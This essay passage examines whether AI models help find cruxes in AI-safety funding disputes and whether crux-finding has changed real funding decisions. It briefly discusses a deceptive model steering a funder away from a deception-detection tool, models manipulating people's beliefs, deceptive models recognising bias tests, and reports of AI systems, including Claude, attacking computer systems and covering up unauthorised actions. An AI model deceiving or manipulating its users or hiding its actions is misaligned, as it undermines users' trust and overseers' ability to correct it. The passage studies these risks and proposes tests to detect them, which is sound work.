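Comparing a model's repeated answers shows which beliefs vary between them, but these may not be the beliefs that two people disagree about. Suppose the funder considering the deception-detection tool asks a model for its verdict 20 times and compares the answers, as Reber and colleagues did with forecasts. The answers differ on whether the tool would catch most deceptive models, so the method reports that as the crux. All 20 answers rest on the assumption that a developer would hold back a model that failed the test. The method misses this assumption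 because the answers don't differ over it, even though the funder's own verdict depends on it and her colleague disputes it.

She could instead give the model her own reasons and her colleague's, but it may still miss a lot. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) tests whether models can detect disagreements that the people in a conversation haven't noticed. Ruth and Karim had this kind of disagreement when they both said "safety work" but only one of them was counting the safety teams at AI companies. GPT-5.4 scored 49.5% on a measure that penalises both missed disagreements and false alarms. When it first had to pick out the four most ambiguous expressions and ask about those, it scored 9.7%.

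To guard against a plausible but wrong crux, the funder can use the usual check from double crux and ask herself whether the opposite answer would change her vote. This takes a minute and doesn't require her to trust the model. The check won't reveal a crux that the model left out, so she and her colleague should each write down their own cruxes before they see the model's list.

A model can also favour one side without saying anything false. If nine of the ten cruxes it lists are ways the grant could fail, the funder will probably spend her time on those. It has more chances to influence her in a conversation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied conversations in which a model was trying to manipulate people, and found that their beliefs shifted by about 16 points on average. That figure counts movement in either direction, and the researchers measured it straight afterwards, so the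 lasting effect may be much smaller. But the funder is only ten points above her break-even probability, so a fall of 16 points would take the tool's expected value from +1.0 to −0.6.

On questions about AI, there is a further risk that the model isn't neutral. The company that trained it might gain or lose from the project, and training might have influenced how the model talks about regulation or restrictions on AI. For example, a model that was deceiving its developer would have a reason to steer the funder away from the deception-detection tool, which could expose it, and could easily do so by naming a harmless crux. Jiang and colleagues assume that their models are honest, and say that their method is about as vulnerable as debate if the models aren't.

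There appears to be no published test of whether the cruxes models list are biased when the question concerns AI. Researchers could describe the same grant twice, changing only the name of the developer that stands to lose from it, and compare the cruxes the model lists. They could also replace the tool in the description with a safety test for a new drug, keep the structure of the argument, and see whether the model raises the same doubts. These tests would probably reveal unintended bias. A deceptive model might recognise them, so a clean result would be less reassuring about deceptive models, which matter most.

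Using models from several companies helps with biases specific to one company's models, but not with biases the models share. It is safer to give a model work that people can check line by line, such as the draft experiments in the dispute about faces.

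## Whether finding cruxes has changed decisions

Learning something about a crux can change a funder's probability estimate, her verdict on the grant, and her action. The funder considering the deception-detection tool supports it as long as she thinks there is more than a 60% chance that developers will hold back a model that fails the test. If a report lowers her estimate from 70% to 65%, only the estimate has changed. If it lowers her estimate to 55%, her verdict changes too, because she now expects the grant to do harm. Her action changes only if she turns the grant down, which she might not do if she has already signed the contract or her colleagues outvote her.

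Most research on crux-finding covers only people's probabilities or opinions. Evidence about whether finding cruxes changes what people do comes mainly from funders, research teams and individuals who have publicly explained what they changed and why.

### Funders who offered prizes for changing their minds

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, offered large prizes to anyone who could change its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, published his probabilities for three claims and the changes to those probabilities that would win a prize.

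| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

Going from 15% to 35% triples the odds, and going from 15% to 75% multiplies them by 17. Beckstead chose such large changes because they would have clearer consequences for the fund's work. He thought the fund might be wrong to focus on AI at all, or might be focusing on the wrong parts of the problem, and that finding out would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. But he didn't say which grants the fund would drop at 7% or add at 35%.

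He said he based the 15% on Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument about power-seeking AI, which he found largely reasonable. He would probably change his estimate if someone convinced him that the premises were much more or less likely than Carlsmith thought. So at least one funder was using an argument broken into premises to set a probability that guided his spending.

The contest was due to run until 23 December, but in November FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, by then writing only for himself, added a note saying the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes. The fund's spending ended before anyone could find out whether an essay would have changed where the money went.

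Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller contest, offering $225,000. Schukraft (2022) said in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest would accept work posted since 23 September, so people who had been writing for the Future Fund's prizes could still enter. Open Philanthropy asked about two of Beckstead's three claims: the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first and about 5% to 50% on the second.

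Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 entries. One of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years, and a second-place prize went to one arguing that deceptive alignment is less than 1% likely by default. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". He didn't name any probability or grant that the entries had changed.

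When a reader asked how Open Philanthropy had updated, Schukraft replied that the organisation doesn't have a single view, and that even for the judges he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". The judges had been looking for good challenges, so he wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges.

Outsiders may have had little new to tell Open Philanthropy, which would explain this without assuming that the judges were stubborn. It had been examining its own assumptions for years. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls joining a team there in 2019 whose job was to investigate the key beliefs behind its priorities. The judges' estimates of the risk also differed tenfold. If someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% can both support a programme of AI grants, an essay that moves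 a judge from 20% to 12% won't change the programme. The contest may have been about beliefs that weren't cruxes for the spending.

GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, ran a similar contest in autumn 2022. It said in *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022) that good entries might change how it allocates millions of dollars. It received 49 entries. A researcher extracted 100 separate suggestions from them and tracked what GiveWell planned to do about each. GiveWell expected one of the two winning entries to change its estimate of a water-chlorination programme's cost-effectiveness by roughly 5–10%. The other winner argued that GiveWell was likely to give too much to programmes with uncertain estimates, and GiveWell said it should consider a more systematic approach. GiveWell expected the contest to shift some money between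 programmes but not to change which charities were on its list.

The biggest change came from a critique that had inspired the contest. Happier Lives Institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022* summarises the argument that the economic benefits of treating children for worms fade over time. The institute calculated that this cut the total economic benefit by 60% and put nearly all the deworming charities below GiveWell's bar for funding. GiveWell accepted part of this and expected to lower its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10–30%. It roughly estimated that the correction would have influenced $2 million to $8 million in past grants, but that figure doesn't show how much money GiveWell actually moved.

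GiveWell could be this specific because it estimates each programme's value in a spreadsheet and has a funding threshold. It generally wants a programme to do at least ten times as much good as giving the same money to poor people in cash. If a critic persuaded it to cut its estimates for two charities by 20%, one that stood at 12 times cash would fall to 9.6 and lose its funding, while one that stood at 15 would fall to 12 and keep it. Few people could produce such a figure for an AI safety grant. GiveWell's question was also easier, because these critics disputed how much good the programmes do, not whether they do harm.

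### Stepping down over doubts about sign

Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk because of doubts about whether its work helps or harms. The centre tries to prevent s-risks, which are futures containing suffering on an astronomical scale. In the statement it published when he stepped down (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025), Clifton wrote that over the previous year or so he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce s-risk, so he didn't think it made sense for him to lead the centre.

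Clifton had concluded that he couldn't tell whether the work helps or harms, like a funder whose range of probabilities extends both above and below break-even. Anthony DiGiovanni and the two other researchers on the centre's conceptual team came to a similar view.

Clifton planned to keep working at the centre part-time, mostly helping with the handover. He would also work part-time at the grant-maker Polaris Ventures, leading its grants on animal welfare and helping with its grants on AI. He thought animal welfare was more likely to be worthwhile by his own standards, but that the same doubts might undermine it too. Arguments had changed his verdict and then led him to change jobs. He says they came from long thought and discussion, and doesn't mention double crux or any other formal technique.

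The organisation changed less than he did. The board and the rest of the staff didn't share his conclusion, and the new leaders, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, said they took the arguments seriously but were still convinced that the mission should continue. Some of the organisation's research does address the problem he raised. *Summer Update 2025* (Taylor, 2025) describes a project to work out which interventions reduce s-risks and when to use them, because many intuitive approaches backfire.

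Taylor decided to leave after six months as interim research director, largely because her ethical views differed from the centre's. Evidence that the centre's work reliably reduced s-risk might have persuaded Clifton to return, but it would have done much less to persuade Taylor to stay.

### Research teams that changed direction

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into components that people can hopefully recognise as concepts. They had started from the testable belief that if the method was ever going to help with ambitious tasks such as detecting deception, it should already do something that simpler tools couldn't.

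They chose the task of spotting harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks that weren't in the detector's training data. The simpler tool was a linear probe, a basic classifier trained on labelled examples of the model's internal activity, and it was almost perfect even on the new tricks. A detector that used a single component from a sparse autoencoder couldn't learn the training examples properly. One that used about 20 components could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

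Smith and colleagues said these results weren't enough by themselves to justify a change of direction. But other groups had also found disappointing results on related tasks, and the team reasoned that if the method were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find cases where it beat the alternatives. They moved on to other work, including studying models built to deceive, and said they would return to the method for an especially important and tractable research question, or if there were real progress on its main faults.

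Of these cases, this one comes closest to the textbook procedure, because the team named a belief, tested it, judged it less likely and moved its effort elsewhere. One of the researchers, Rohin Shah, had found it hard to name a single crux when he talked with Scott Garrabrant. This question was much narrower, which probably helped. Google DeepMind's wider turn to practical problems followed later that year.

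Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift, for different reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He attributes the shift mostly to changes in what the models can do and how they behave. Anthropic's newest models are much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch less. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and someone needs to investigate why.

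Both teams explained the change by what would be most useful. Neither said that it had come to think its earlier work did harm.

### Events and arguments

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He credits much of this change to AI's progress in mathematics, where in about three years it went from adding unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Several participants in the 2023 trial had also changed their forecasts in response to news.

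But the news couldn't have done this without an argument, because someone could watch AI solve famous problems and conclude only that AI is good at mathematics. Patel also believes that AI research resembles the part of mathematics where AI does best, because researchers can measure whether a change made a model better. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel doesn't dispute this, but he thinks AI research depends much less on that kind of originality. He had also spent months debating the subject, on his podcast and elsewhere, so even he may not be able to tell how much events influenced him and how much those debates did.

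For a year and a half, Patel argued that models are less productive than they seem because they lack basic abilities to learn. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still thinks they are worse than people at almost everything, but he now expects AI systems good at AI research to make up for those weaknesses within a year or so. He still holds the main belief against his new position, but it is no longer a crux for him.

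Patel describes a change in a forecast. That change could shift a verdict on a safety project in either direction, because less time makes a slow research programme less likely to help and a quick one more urgent.

Two weeks later he hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagreed mainly about the chance that AI would outdo every human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference, that the world needs a workable plan at either figure, and that antagonising China is a mistake if superintelligence will require a global treaty. But Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development, while Kokotajlo thought people would probably lose control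 unless the companies slowed down substantially.

Finding the crux was useful even if neither of them changed their probability estimates, because it separated the proposals they could both support from one on which they still disagreed.

### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured how one evening's discussion affected an audience. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

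About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after. In one, they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges. Using the midpoints, Kestin and Soares calculated that the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterward, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

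| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Went up | No change | Went down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One other person, who had heard nothing before, raised their estimate. The groups started with similar estimates, so having more room to change doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates changed more. The result for experts depends on two people who lowered their estimates.

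The pattern is plausible, since someone who already knows Soares's arguments learns less from hearing them again. But the study had no comparison group, one of its two authors was the speaker, and people answered the second survey right after listening to him. Some may have given the answer they thought he wanted, and nobody knows whether the changes lasted. People also rated their earlier familiarity only afterwards, so those who had just learned a lot may have underestimated how much they had known before. That would make newcomers seem to move further than they did.

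The survey also shows that people can change their probability estimates without changing their verdicts much. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose only from 93% before the event to 96% after it, though the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether anyone planned to donate, change jobs or write to a politician. The people who decide on safety grants probably resemble the respondents in the bottom two rows of the table more than those in the top row, so a public talk is unlikely to change their views much.

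### Why so few decisions have changed

Few people have tried to change decisions by finding cruxes, which partly explains why it has had so little effect. The Future Fund's contest ended when the fund collapsed, and neither it nor Open Philanthropy offered a prize for reversing a decision on a particular grant. But Open Philanthropy had 135 entries as well as its own team, so a lack of effort can't fully explain why its judges changed their views so little.

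Timing probably explains more. GiveWell's critics could point to studies that already existed, and Smith and colleagues could run their test and see the result. Nobody could settle Beckstead's claims about 2043, 2070 and 2100 before a deadline in December 2022, so entrants had to rely mostly on argument. A funder who has to decide this year is in the same position. If she knows that her verdict depends on what happens in 2043, she knows what to argue about, but she still has to act on the probability she has now. Clifton is an exception. He acted without waiting for any result, because he had concluded that the effects were too hard to judge.

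Organisations also change more slowly than the people in them. If four members of a five-person committee support a grant and one of them changes her mind, the committee still approves it by three votes to two. At the Center on Long-Term Risk, the director and a whole research team changed their minds, but the organisation kept its mission. This matters less where one person has a lot of influence, as Beckstead did at the Future Fund.

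Funders may also be reluctant to admit a mistake. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit it had been a mistake. He planned to have a panel of superforecasters review leading entries and recommend prizes for any that the fund had unfairly passed over. A funder can draw complaints merely by seeming to change its mind. When Open Philanthropy announced its winners, one reader was "really quite upset" because the organisation appeared to be growing less worried about AI just as the danger became urgent.

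Clifton had believed for six years that reducing s-risk was the most important thing in the world, and he wrote that giving up that hope came with "no small sense of loss". The researchers at Google DeepMind had much less to lose, since they could stay in the same field and use the same skills. That may be why researchers are more willing to report that a method was less useful than they had hoped than to report that it did harm. Another possible reason is that few of them think it did. A researcher who decided that her work was harmful could also take another job without saying why, and there would be no record that she had changed her mind.
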